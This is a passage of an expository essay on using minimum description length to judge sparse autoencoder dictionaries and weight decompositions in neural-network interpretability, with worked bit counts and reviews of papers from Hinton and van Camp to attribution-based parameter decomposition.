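# Description length as a criterion for sparse features and sparse connections in neural networks

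## Networks, features and counting in bits

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation of a set of data is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the explanation itself and to describe the data using that explanation. Statisticians have used the principle since the late 1970s to decide, for example, how many terms a fitted curve should have. Researchers have since applied it in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs.

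Interpretability researchers prefer explanations in which few units are active at once and few connections matter. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that this sparsity is usually a proxy for how well people can understand an explanation. Human ratings of understandability are slow to collect, and no training procedure can optimise them directly. Description length gives a separate reason to prefer sparsity. Every active unit and every connection takes bits to describe, so a sparse explanation should be short. The strength of this argument depends on what the description has to include.

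### Inside a network

A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the units produce are called activations, and they change with the input. In the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the state at a given layer is a list of 768 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word).

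A single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is something in the activations that corresponds to a concept. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent each feature with its own direction, and the interference between features stays small as long as few are present together. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several concepts can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

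If superposition is roughly right, the natural move is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. It takes a vector of activations *h* and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D, with nearly all the z's equal to zero.

The *d*'s are directions that the SAE learns during training and then keeps fixed, and the *z*'s measure how strongly each direction is present on this input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is active when its *z* is not zero. Many papers call latents "features", but "latent" is safer because the network may not use what the SAE learned. *D* is the dictionary size, and L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

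Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. The standard method minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the *z*'s. Penalising L0 would be more direct, but L0 is a count that changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values.

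A list of active latents describes a state of the network, but not how one state leads to the next. To show that, researchers draw a computational graph with enough detail to recompute the output. Its nodes are units, which can be neurons, latents or whole blocks of the network, and its edges are the direct influences between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. Connections are sparse when the graph has few edges.

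### The price of a name

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a numbered list of *D* items, and the sender wants to point to one of them. Since *b* binary digits can distinguish 2^b items, this takes log₂ *D* bits, or about 14.6 for *D* = 25,000. The number of digits sent must be whole, but the rounding hardly matters over a long message, and MDL uses only the lengths of codes, not the digits themselves.

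That price treats all items alike. If some come up more often than others, the sender does better to give the common ones short codewords and the rare ones long codewords. There is a limit to this, since short codewords are scarce: only two strings have length one, four have length two, and so on. The exact constraint, Kraft's inequality, is that the sum of 2^(−length) over all items cannot exceed 1. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so a code and a probability distribution are interchangeable, and an item of probability *P* gets a codeword of length −log₂ P. The average length is then

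H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

the entropy of the distribution. No code that the two parties fix in advance does better on average.

For a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability *p*, the formula becomes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). A fair coin takes one bit per toss. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald considers a string of 10,000 binary digits in which about one in five is a 1. H(0.2) is about 0.72, so the string needs about 7,200 bits. Digits from a fair coin allow no such saving. Whatever code the parties agree on beforehand, the chance that it shortens the string by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. They must agree on the code beforehand because anyone who has already seen the string can invent a code that represents it as "1".

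Interpretability also requires counting the bits needed to name several items at once. An ordered list of *k* items chosen from *D* takes *k* log₂ *D* bits. If the order carries no information, the sender only has to specify one of the C(*D*,*k*) possible sets, where C(*D*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *D*. This takes log₂ C(*D*,*k*) bits.

An SAE for GPT-2 that Ayonrinde and colleagues use as an example has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. The cost of saying which 65 depends on the code:

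| Code | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| A 0 or 1 for every latent | 25,000 |
| An ordered list of 65 latents, 65 × log₂ 25,000 | about 950 |
| An unordered set of 65 latents, log₂ C(25,000, 65) | about 648 |
| An entropy code for each latent separately, 25,000 × H(0.0026) | about 652 |

The list takes 302 bits more than the set because 65 latents can be ordered in 65! ways, and log₂(65!) is about 302. The SAE adds the latents up, so their order makes no difference and those bits are unnecessary. The 648 bits for the set are enough only if the receiver already has the number of active latents, 65. Sending that number takes up to another 15 bits.

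The last row treats every latent as equally likely to be active (65 in 25,000 is 0.0026). Real latents differ in how often they fire. A receiver who knows their individual frequencies needs fewer than 652 bits on average, and one who also knows which latents tend to fire together needs fewer still. The figure of 648 bits assumes a receiver who knows only the dictionary and the number of active latents, so it is not a lower bound. Any description length depends on a similar assumption about what the receiver knows.

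### Two-part codes

So far the receiver has had the dictionary for free. The MDL principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes the sender pay for the model too. In its simplest form the message is a two-part code, and the best model is the one that minimises

L(model) + L(data given model).

Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but it leaves large errors that the sender must also encode. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors, but its coefficients take as many bits as the data. The total number of bits is smallest for a curve somewhere between these two, which follows the trend but not the scatter.

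Once a model assigns probabilities to data, the second term has only one sensible value, −log₂ P(data given model). The first term depends on the code used to describe the model, since the same model can be long in one code and short in another. Grünwald warns that the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary" unless some further principle determines the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which constructs two-part codes for transformers (the architecture behind current language models), notes the same freedom in choosing a code. Using codes general enough to express any computable regularity partly solves the problem, because such codes agree on the shortest total up to an additive constant. The constant does not grow with the data, so the choice among these codes matters little for large datasets but can decide the result for small ones.

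Much of the later theory moved away from two-part codes for this reason. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents a version of MDL that generalises both penalised likelihood and Bayesian methods. The two-part form still suits interpretability, where the goal is a model that people can inspect.

An SAE fits this coding scheme fairly directly. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then sends the active latents and their values for each input. The dictionary takes a fixed number of bits, while the bits for the latents grow with the number of inputs, so on a large enough dataset the latents make up most of the description length.

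### Precision and tolerance

Activations and weights are real numbers, and writing out all the digits of a real number takes infinitely many bits, so any finite count requires rounding. If values have probability density *p* and the sender rounds them to steps of width δ, a value *x* takes about −log₂ p(x) − log₂ δ bits. Halving the step adds one bit to every number in the message. In the GPT-2 example, Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for the strength of each active latent, which adds 455 bits per token to those needed to name the latents. At 14 bits it would add 910, giving the same SAE a much longer description length.

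MDL can determine the rounding step for a model's parameters. Coarser rounding shortens the description of the model but makes the errors larger, which lengthens the description of the data, and the best step minimises the total. With *n* observations the right spacing is typically about 1/√n, because parameter values much closer together than that fit the data almost equally well. Each parameter then takes about ½ log₂ n bits, half of what a spacing of 1/n would require. Choosing the step this way is harder for networks with very many weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a weakness of two-part codes, because the designer has to pick some precision and that choice shifts the balance between model and data.

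An SAE never reproduces the activations exactly. The sender can either transmit the remaining error, rounded to the precision of the original data, so that the receiver recovers everything, or agree on a tolerance ε and ignore any error below it. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a tolerance, and look for the shortest description among SAEs whose error stays within ε. They measure the error either as distance from the true activations or as the loss in the network's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activations.

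A bit count that allows some error is meaningful only in comparison with another count that has the same error tolerance. The GPT-2 SAE captures 93% of the variance in the activations, so Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that it is slightly unfair to compare its bit count with the number of bits needed to send the activations in full. How the error is measured also matters, because an error that is small as a distance may still affect something the network relies on.

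### Earlier uses in neural networks

Penalizing a network for its description length is an older idea than interpretability. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors. If the weights and errors both follow bell curves of fixed width, the total length is the sum of squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. The second term is weight decay, a penalty that was already in common use and that this result showed to be a crude form of MDL.

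Hinton and van Camp thought it wasteful, because it charges for every weight at the same precision. Their alternative was to describe each weight by a bell curve *Q* with its own mean and width, and to charge for the distance between *Q* and a bell curve *P* that sender and receiver had agreed on beforehand:

cost = ∫ Q(w) log [Q(w)/P(w)] dw.

To send a weight, the sender uses random bits to draw a precise value from *Q*, then encodes that value in full under *P*. Once the receiver has the weights and the errors, he can rerun the learning procedure, reconstruct *Q* and recover the random bits the sender used. Because the message also conveyed those bits, they are subtracted from its length, which gives the formula above. A weight whose value can vary as widely as *P* allows adds nothing to the description length. A weight can therefore need few bits without being zero, as long as the network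 works about as well whatever the exact value.

Two later papers extended the idea to activations and pruning. Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, derived a training objective for autoencoders from MDL, an early case of counting the bits needed to describe a representation as well as the weights. In 2011, *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* gave a description-length loss that works for most networks and a pruning rule that removes a large share of the weights.

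The closest precursor to the SAE work comes from image processing. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) wanted to describe small image patches as sums of a few dictionary entries without setting the dictionary size or the sparsity by hand. Their message consists of the dictionary, the coefficients and the error. For a dictionary of p entries, they use log₂ p bits to state k, the number of non-zero coefficients, log₂ C(p,k) bits to identify them, one bit for each sign, and further bits for the magnitudes. For a typical patch, identifying the active entries took more bits than stating their magnitudes, as in the GPT-2 example.

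With a dictionary of 250 entries, the code compressed test photographs from 8 bits per pixel in raw form to 4.1. It was less decisive for choosing the size of the dictionary. Ramírez and Sapiro compared three search procedures on one standard test image. Pruning a large dictionary left 170 entries and gave 5.13 bits per pixel. Growing one from nothing stopped at 34 entries and 5.19 bits, and a quicker variant stopped at 20 entries and 5.22. The dictionaries differ in size by a factor of more than eight, but the totals differ by less than 2%. The largest dictionary gave the shortest description, but by so little that anyone with a mild preference for small dictionaries could reasonably have chosen a smaller one.

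In all this work it was fairly clear that the receiver wanted the correct outputs or the pixels. Someone trying to understand a network wants something less definite. Yang and colleagues observe that even in the theory of why networks generalise, "compression" refers to the weights in some papers and to the internal representations in others, and it is unclear whether the two are aspects of one property. In interpretability there are even more options. One could count the bits needed to describe the latents active on each input, or the parts of the weights that the input uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes the latter possible by splitting a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original. One could also count the bits needed to describe the edges of the computational graph, or whatever the explanation fails to predict. The same network can look simple by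 one of these measures and complicated by another, so anyone who claims that sparse explanations are short has to say first what they are counting.

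## The first view: describe the active features briefly

The simplest approach is to count which latents are active on each input, and how strongly. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this count by treating an SAE as a protocol for sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder (the dictionary and the rule for adding up its entries) once. For each activation vector, the sender runs the SAE's encoder and transmits the resulting latents, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the vector to within the agreed tolerance. The latents and the decoder together form an explanation of the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues define an explanation as any statement that gives some information about the thing explained, so good explanations have to be distinguished from bad ones mainly by length and tolerance.

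If the friend doesn't know how often each latent fires, the description length (DL) per input, not counting the decoder, is at most about

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D),

where *B* is the number of bits for the strength of an active latent and log₂ *D* is the price of naming it. The formula shows in what sense sparsity is a special case of brevity. If *B* and *D* are fixed, the number of bits is proportional to L0, and the sparsest description is the shortest. If *D* can vary, the two come apart, because a lower L0 usually requires a larger dictionary, in which every name is longer. Pushing L0 all the way down to 1 takes a dictionary with an entry for every activation vector in the data. That is the best possible score on sparsity, but the "explanation" is a lookup table, and for GPT-2 it takes far more bits than an ordinary SAE.

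### Latents that make sense one at a time

Brevity can't be the only requirement, since a file compression program also produces short descriptions and nobody can read them. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active latents, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Someone who understands each latent separately also understands them together. The meaning of addition depends on the kind of explanation. Activations are added as vectors, and English explanations are added roughly by putting words side by side, as in "big", "blue", "bouncy", "ball".

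They require that a latent's meaning not depend on which others are active, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A dictionary of 25,000 latents contains more than 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how the latents in every pair change each other's meaning. The condition also matters for experiments, because researchers want to predict the effect of strengthening or removing one latent without checking all the others.

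An SAE whose decoder adds up vectors satisfies independent additivity automatically. So does a decoder that arranges latents in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, because a reader can treat each tree as a unit. A powerful nonlinear decoder might give shorter descriptions than either, but Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude it because one latent's contribution could then depend on all the others. They therefore compare description lengths only among descriptions that satisfy independent additivity.

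They also infer from it that the total description length is the sum of the lengths for the individual latents. This doesn't strictly follow, because a linear decoder adds up the same vectors however the sender encoded the latents, and encoding them jointly can save bits. It's better to treat separate coding as a further assumption, which gives each latent its own description length.

### Choosing an SAE by its length

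The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a tolerance for the error.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different dictionary sizes and sparsities, that stay within it.
3. Round the strengths of the latents more and more coarsely until the error reaches the tolerance, which gives the precision the message needs.
4. Make a histogram of the rounded strengths of each latent, zero included, compute its entropy, and add up the entropies.
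5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

All latents get the same rounding step, but some take more bits to describe than others. A latent that is only on or off has a histogram with two bars, so it takes at most one bit, while one with many different strengths takes more.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs on the images themselves, with no other network involved, and matched them at a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding the strengths to about 5 bits changed this error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error varied between SAEs.

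SAEs with narrow dictionaries and many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and recording the latents' strengths took most of the bits. SAEs with very wide dictionaries and few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training set. Recording their strengths took few bits, but identifying which latents were active took many. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these two, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

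Most people would hope for strokes, because they are reusable parts rather than dots or memorised examples. But the latents were identified as strokes by looking at a sample, and no one rated how understandable the dictionaries were. The experiment shows that description length has a minimum at an intermediate dictionary size and that the latents there look sensible.

An earlier experiment tested this approach on synthetic data, where the true features were known. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Bricken, Batson and colleagues proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They generated sparse vectors, projected them at random into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the original structure with dictionaries of different sizes. For each attempt, they fitted a histogram to the entries of the code and the dictionary and added up the bits,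 this time including the dictionary. When they plotted error against bits, the curve turned back, or "bounced", at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. Solutions of that size gave the best combinations of error and length and came closest to the true directions.

The team asked readers to treat this as something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. They added that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The MNIST minimum is such a bounce in real data, though not in a network's activations. Nobody knows the true number of features in handwritten digits.

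The choice of tolerance may also affect which SAE ranks best. In the online discussion of the work, a reader asked whether one SAE might be better at a low number of bits and another at a high number. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected this if the number of bits per strength stayed constant, but they had not tested it rigorously. If the ranking does change, the best dictionary for a set of activations depends on how much error is acceptable.

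### Where bits and L0 disagree

When researchers train larger dictionaries on the same activations, a latent often splits into several more specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and it can be useful. In one small language model, a latent for mathematical terminology split into latents for quantifiers, category theory and other topics, which a reader might want to distinguish. But the same line of work also found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that minimising L0 encourages splitting whether or not it is useful, and that minimising bits limits it.

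In one example, two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. A dictionary with one latent per feature can represent all four combinations, with both latents active when both features are present. Another dictionary has three latents that are never active together, one each for A without B, B without A, and both. The two dictionaries are equally accurate. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that A and B are present, and *q* the probability that both are. The first dictionary has an L0 (average number of active latents) of p_A + p_B and needs H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits, where H is the binary entropy. The second has an L0 of p_A + p_B − q and needs H(p_A − q) + H(p_B − q) + H(q) bits.

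Suppose each feature is present on a tenth of inputs:

| Probability of both | Dictionary | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 0.01 | Three exclusive latents | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 0.08 | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 0.08 | Three exclusive latents | 0.12 | 0.685 |

L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, as it always is if the features ever occur together, but the number of bits depends on how often they do. At a joint probability of 0.01, the features are independent and a separate latent for the combination wastes bits, though a joint code would remove the difference. At 0.08, they nearly always occur together, and the extra latent shortens the description by over a quarter. With these feature frequencies, the break-even point is a joint probability of about 0.025, or a correlation of about 0.16.

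This is a definite rule, which L0 does not provide, but it is purely statistical. Two unrelated concepts that happen to co-occur in the training text would get a joint latent, while a rare combination that a reader would find important might not. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the threshold for splitting should be even higher in a dictionary of fixed size, because the joint latent takes a place that could be used for a new direction that reduces the error.

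They get a sharper disagreement from hierarchies. All birds are animals. A standard SAE would tend to learn a latent for "bird" and another for "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. L0 is then p_A, the probability of an animal, and the cost is H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B). The alternative is to send "animal" first, and then, only if the answer is yes, whether the animal is a bird. This costs

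H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B / p_A),

which is never more than the cost of the exclusive latents. L0 goes up, however, because a bird now activates two latents. The expected number is p_A + p_B. (The paper gives p_A plus the probability that an animal is a bird, which looks like a slip, since the second latent is active only when there is an animal at all.)

The savings from a hierarchy can be very small. If a tenth of inputs involve animals and half of those are birds, the exclusive latents take 0.573 bits and the hierarchy takes 0.569, while L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15. With animals in half of all inputs and birds in a quarter, the hierarchy reduces the description from 1.62 bits to 1.50, but few latents in a sparse dictionary are active that often. These savings also require the encoder and decoder to have the hierarchy built in. If "animal" and "bird" are coded as unrelated latents, the first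 example takes 0.755 bits, much more than the 0.573 for the exclusive latents.

### Which latents explain this activation?

So far the choice has been between dictionaries. L0 can also fail to settle which latents of a single dictionary explain a given activation vector. On one input the number of active latents is a whole number, so ties are easy to come by. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, and d₃ happens to equal d₂ − 3d₁ (ignoring the usual rule that every direction has length one). Then

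d₁ + d₂ = 4d₁ + d₃.

Both sides use two latents and give exactly the same vector. This would be harmless if the labels were perfect, because a reader could learn from the label of d₃ that it is d₂ minus some d₁. But actual labels are short phrases that a person or a language model writes after looking at where the latent fires, so someone who reads the labels of d₁ and d₂ may come away with quite a different account from someone who reads those of d₁ and d₃.

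In practice the encoder outputs one of the two, but it is only a quick way of finding latents that work, and another encoder for the same dictionary could output the other. The sum of the strengths would also break the tie, since it is 2 on the left and 5 on the right. But training uses that sum because L0 has no usable gradient, which is hardly a reason to use it to interpret an activation.

Description length breaks the tie by using the frequencies of the strengths. Suppose that when d₁ is active, its strength is near 1 a quarter of the time and near 4 one time in 64. These values then take 2 and 6 bits, so the left-hand description is shorter unless d₂ takes over 4 bits more to send than d₃. For a fixed code, comparing lengths this way will nearly always give a single answer without adding a third criterion to accuracy and length.

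This is somewhat circular, because the frequencies come from running an encoder over a dataset. If the encoder habitually chose 4d₁ + d₃, a strength of 4 would be common and would therefore get a short code. Avoiding this would require choosing the latents and the code together, which is harder than picking the shorter of two messages.

### What the training objective builds in

The five-step procedure selects among SAEs already trained with some sparsity objective, so it can find only what that objective produces. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimum of the standard objective must satisfy. That objective is squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, with dictionary entries of unit length and no negative strengths. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only when another one is firing.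 For example, a "Labrador" latent can't coexist with a "dog" latent that is active for every dog.

Suppose the activation for a labrador is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one, for "dog" and for "labrador". Representing it with two latents of strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single latent that points along the sum is just as accurate, but its strength, and so its penalty, is only √2, about 1.41. Training therefore moves towards a labrador latent that includes the dog direction, and a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors. Researchers had noticed such gaps in general latents and called this feature absorption.

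This weakens part of the case for selecting SAEs by description length. The animal-and-bird tree has the shorter description, but it is not an optimum of the standard objective, so a researcher who trains a hundred standard SAEs and measures their description lengths shouldn't expect to find it among them. For the same reason, finding no hierarchy in an SAE is poor evidence that the network has none.

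If the dictionary is large enough, merging any two latents that are active on the same input produces this saving, even if they aren't part of a hierarchy. Dorrell shows that in the limit there is an optimal dictionary with one latent for every data point, or for every ray of points that lie in the same direction. Splitting therefore has no natural stopping point under the standard objective, but a penalty on the number of bits needed to identify the active latents would provide one.

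Dorrell checked the condition on a GPT-2 SAE. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on the kind of text the SAE had been trained on. Violations appeared when the SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, or computer code. These are necessary conditions for an idealised encoder and a particular penalty, so they don't directly cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values, such as those in the MNIST experiment.

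Dictionaries that are too narrow can instead mix concepts within a latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, trained a toy SAE with three latents, two of them active at a time, on data built from four concepts. Each latent started out representing nearly one concept, but the latents then rotated towards mixtures because mixtures gave a smaller error. They prove that whenever the most accurate SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an unmixed one can match its accuracy only with a higher L0, by an amount that depends on how often the concepts occur together. They measure length by L0, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to length in bits. The splitting example suggests a similar result for bits, though, because a latent for the combination saved bits at a joint probability of 0.08.

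Replacing L0 with bits also keeps the assumption that inputs are unrelated. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patches of an image doesn't change a standard SAE's loss, provided the latents move with them. The objective therefore doesn't encourage neighbouring patches of grass to share a "grass" latent. When they added a term that ties neighbouring patches together, the SAE recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but was somewhat less accurate on real images. Shuffling doesn't change the entropies in the five-step procedure either, because they depend only on how often each latent takes each value, not on where.

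### Training on bits

Training many SAEs and keeping only one takes a lot of compute. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest putting the entropy of the latents into the training loss. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) have come closest to this so far, in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The entropy of real-valued latents is hard to compute, so they made every latent either 0 or 1. Their loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error. The first is an entropy computed from how often each latent is on within a batch of 512 inputs. The second penalises latents that vary together, so that the sum of the separate entropies stays close to the true joint entropy. A step from 0 to 1 has no slope that training can use, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve.

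To test it, they made each vector by going through *r* fixed directions and adding each one with probability one half, so that each vector contained exactly *r* bits of information. The autoencoder's entropy was close to *r* with the two extra terms and clearly too high without them. On language models, Cho and colleagues report no latents that are active nearly all the time, and more interpretable latents than any of the SAE variants they compared. The interpretability result relies on their own scoring method, in which a language model judges whether the inputs that activate a latent have something in common.

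This method trains on only part of the description length. The loss leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. For each latent, the published formula keeps only the −p log₂ p part of the entropy, which is a fair approximation when latents are rarely on. A one-bit latent can only be on or off, so the method needs several latents, or a later step that combines them, to represent a feature that varies in strength.

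Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used description length to compare designs but left it out of the training loss. Their dictionaries consist of blocks of a few directions that switch on together. Ayonrinde and colleagues had mentioned this arrangement as a promising kind of tree. The sender names each active block instead of each direction in it. With 8,192 blocks of three directions and 16 blocks active, the names take about 164 bits, whereas choosing 48 of the same 24,576 directions freely would take about 497. But the sender has to transmit every coordinate inside an active block, including those near zero.

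Fel and colleagues count the names, the coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary in their total. To set the tolerance, they rounded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely until its performance on tasks fell. Classification and segmentation held up until the rounded activations captured only about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%. At the 80% level, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and the shortest descriptions used two to four directions per block. When they allowed up to 16 directions, the average block still used only about three. This is better evidence for the method than MNIST, because the data come from a real network and the tolerance is based on task performance. With blocks, independent additivity applies to whole blocks rather than single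 directions, since a reader can understand the blocks one at a time but not the directions inside them.

### Results without connections

The main limit of this view is that it describes the results of a network's computation but not how the network got them. The latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 summarise the state there. If another network reached the same states by a different route, even by looking them up in an enormous table, its description at that layer would have the same length. Measuring the tolerance on the network's predictions does not change this. It ensures that the rebuilt activations still work when the later layers process them, but the receiver is given those layers separately from the description and learns nothing about what they do.

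Leaving out the connections also affects the bit count. Describing every layer this way requires sending a new set of latents for each one, although the latents at layer 8 largely follow from those at layer 7. A receiver who knew the connections could work out the layer 8 latents without being sent them.

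## The second view: describe the parameters each input uses

A list of active latents leaves out the weights, which determine how one state of a network leads to the next. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting up the weights instead of the activations. They string all the weights of a network together into one long vector θ and look for parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that add up to it:

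θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One component could hold that part of the weights and be zero elsewhere. The network would need this component for inputs about the colour of the sky, but removing it would not change the output on other inputs. The mechanistic description length of an input is the number of bits needed to describe the components that the network uses on that input. Braun and colleagues define a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise this length, averaged over the training data.

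### The case for splitting the weights

Braun and colleagues argue for splitting the weights partly because of feature splitting. When a layer applies a simple linear map to *d*-dimensional activations, a larger dictionary can describe what the layer does with finer and rarer latents. Each new latent adds connections, although the layer is as simple as before. Parameter components have to add up to the actual weights, which limits how finely they can divide the map.

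A layer that copies its input shows how the limit works. The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, which reads the activations along one direction and writes along one direction. If such a component copies one feature exactly, its diagonal entries add up to 1. The diagonal entries of the whole layer add up to *d*, so the layer can be split into only *d* such components, even if the activations contain many more features.

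Someone could exploit a loophole by inventing components that each do one task well but have nothing to do with the real weights, then adding a last component equal to θ minus all the others. The sum would be correct, and each input would need only one component. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the components an input doesn't use can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. The invented components fail this test because removing the last one while keeping the others leaves nothing to cancel them.

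The requirement assumes that mechanisms simply add together in the weights. This is roughly true of theoretical constructions in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons, but whether it is true of large trained networks is an empirical question.

Researchers have found "feature" hard to define. If the assumption holds, a feature could be defined as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat" would then be a feature, but "cat or car" would not, unless the network had a mechanism for the combination. The components can also span layers and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), whereas a standard SAE describes the activations at one place in the network.

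### The ideal description length

Suppose first that every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. For each input, the sender tells the receiver how much each component contributed to the output. This number is the component's attribution, and α is the number of bits used to write it down. Sending all *C* attributions costs *C*α bits. If most of them are zero, it is cheaper to list only the others, each with its name:

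(number of active components) × (α + log₂ C).

With 1,000 components and 8 bits per attribution, the full list takes 8,000 bits, while a list of 20 active components takes about 359 bits. The calculation uses the SAE formula, with components in place of latents.

Some mechanisms may need more than one rank-one piece. Suppose two pieces are always active together. As separate components they cost 2 log₂ *C* + 2α bits. As a single component they share a name, so they cost log₂ *C* + 2α. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, so in general

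L(x) = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components),

where a component that spans several layers has its ranks added up.

The first term favours a few large components and the second favours small ones. All the components would merge into the original network if α were 0, and every component would stay at rank one if α were extremely large. In the example with 1,000 components, two equally common components should merge if each is used in more than about 62% of the cases where the other is used. In the derivation, α is a precision that the error tolerance should determine, but in practice Braun and colleagues treat it as a setting that controls how finely the method divides the network.

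The total number of components has little influence on this length, since doubling *C* adds only one bit per active component. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview with one of the method's inventors, Filan asked why one wouldn't minimise the total. For example, a network that uses components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another uses three per input but six in all. Sharkey answered that the total should be small too, and that training reduces it because the components are trained to imitate a network that reuses its own parts. Filan pointed out that this relies on there being a true decomposition to find. Sharkey had not decided whether natural networks have one, or only a shortest explanation that people happen to prefer.

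### From bits to a training procedure

Like L0, the number of active components and their rank are counts that gradient descent can't reduce directly. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), as Braun and colleagues call their method, uses substitutes. Each training step does the following:

1. Run the network and use gradients to estimate how much the output would change without each component.
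2. Keep the components with the largest attributions, on average *k* per input, and run the network again with only their sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components so that the second output matches the original, all the components together add up to θ, and the active ones have low rank.

The researcher chooses the number of active components, *k*, so the method doesn't minimise it. To keep the rank low, the method uses a penalty called the Schatten norm. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces, whose sizes are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the penalty is the sum of their *p*-th powers, for some *p* below 1. With *p* = ½, two pieces of size 1 have a penalty of 2. One piece of size √2 has the same sum of squares but a penalty of about 1.19, so the penalty pushes training towards fewer pieces.

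After these substitutions the loss no longer measures the length of any message, because adjustable weights have replaced log₂ *C* and α, and the faithfulness term is a squared error in the parameters. Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. The same computation can have a higher total rank when a network spreads it over two layers than when it fits in one. Sharkey told Filan that the team was not entirely happy with the measure.

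### Three toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, so APD should find five rank-one components. Standard matrix factorisations can't find all five, because they produce at most as many components as the rank of the matrix, which is two here. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns. In a version with 40 features and ten dimensions, the average was 0.996. But the components were only about 0.89 and 0.94 as long as the true columns, and the smaller network needed a change in how the team calculated attributions.

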